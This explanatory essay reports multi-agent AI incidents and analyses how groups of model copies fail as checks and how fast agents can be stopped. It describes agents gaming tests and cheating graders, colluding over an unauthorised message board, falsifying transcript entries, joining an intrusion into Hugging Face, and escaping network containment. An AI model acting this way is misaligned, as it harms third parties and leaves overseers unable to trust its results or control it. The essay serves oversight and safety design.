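### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

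In July 2026, many agents in an OpenAI evaluation also faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes what happened next.

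Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to pass without solving their tasks. One agent with a large budget took over an earlier agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

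The agents developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another, though these sometimes broke down. Some agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information. After isolation failed, the agents coordinated well enough to do things that a single agent probably couldn't have done.

About 700 of the agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal answers. They had concluded from the benchmark's paper that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had found the answer improperly. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. About 95% of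 the agents involved were copies of one research model and were likely to read the paper the same way, so asking one another was a poor way to discover the mistake.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the intrusion as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore comes from a self-selected group and is weak evidence of how an agent doing ordinary work would respond to the same messages.

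The first warning was an outage in an internal service on July 4, caused by heavy traffic from agents. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the stored messages, and on July 7 it restarted experiments. Agents were using a new message board within a day.

Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. As a result, the attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped on July 12, so its account doesn't establish that anyone stopped them deliberately.

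Reconstructing the events was also difficult. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created as small tests. METR found no sign of larger falsification, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

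### Why copies make poor checks

METR had too much material to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents involved. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR had another agent review that case, and the reviewing agent suggested that the summary may have made the act sound *too* concerning. These are anecdotes, but the last one shows how a second opinion from a copy of the same model can reinforce an error.

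A vote among copies has the same weakness. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%.

If five agents are each wrong 10% of the time and all make the same errors, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, so the other four agents don't improve accuracy. If half of each agent's errors are shared and the rest are independent, the shared errors make all five wrong together 5% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding another hundred agents with the same shared errors can't bring this below 5%.

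Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper reports no known public link between them.

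*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters have equally large errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

√[(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*].

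Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, a plausible value for people, it falls by 32%. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models won't necessarily do better if errors become more alike as models become more accurate.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

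### What larger groups can catch

A group can make better use of a lone correct agent if one objection is enough to pause a result for an outside check. Suppose each agent has an independent 10% chance of noticing an error. The chance that at least one agent notices it is 41% in a group of five and 99.5% in a group of 50. However, if each agent also wrongly objects to 1% of sound results, a group of 50 pauses 39% of them. Requiring two objections reduces this to 9% and still catches 97% of the errors. If the agents share blind spots, they will catch fewer errors, as they would in a vote.

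Vaid's results support the idea that groups can correct themselves. In one experiment, agents could see the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The AI reviewer that caught 171 of 172 cheats was a copy of the model doing the work. A copy can therefore be a useful check if it inspects code against the rules rather than solving the same problem again, although these cheats may have been unusually easy to spot.

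A Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found both misconduct and resistance to it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the grader. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for techniques found fraudulent ones. According to tbreak, the group had solved 37 problems legitimately before the cheat helped it get proofs of the remaining 34 accepted in 27 minutes.

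About 24% of the agents checked the false proofs, warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part. They outnumbered the cheats but could not block a proof or remove one from the library. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before acceptance. If the platform had held each proof for a few minutes and let an objection block it, the objectors would have had time to keep false proofs out of the library. Such a delay would usually do little harm, because most research agents have no decision deadline.

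### Stopping hundreds of agents at once

If a group can't correct itself, someone outside has to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company uses in research to stop model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If each agent acted once every ten seconds, a pace assumed here for illustration, 1,200 agents could take 4,200 actions in that time. A group of 10,000, the size OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, could take 35,000.

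The delay arises because the system briefly stores the result of its last permission check, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Like a train's permission, the stored result expires. Model output also stops if the central system fails. The stop takes effect where the models run, so it doesn't depend on every researcher having written a working stop function.

Deciding to stop agents can take much longer than stopping them. On September 20, an agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the kill switch failed. At the invented pace above, 1,200 agents would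 take about 1.1 million actions in two and a half hours, so speeding up everything before the final 35 seconds would help far more than eliminating those seconds. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A false alarm that halts 1,200 agents for an hour loses 1,200 hours of agent work, a large loss but usually much easier to recover from than an intrusion.

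Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have already shared. Accepted cheats stay in the record, stolen data may already have left, and programs that the agents started on other companies' computers can keep running. Erasing the record isn't enough if the next agents get the same impossible tasks and can still reach one another, as OpenAI's experience between July 6 and 8 shows. A restart needs a clean record, fresh agents and a repaired test, because an agent that finds the fault on its own can start the cheating again.
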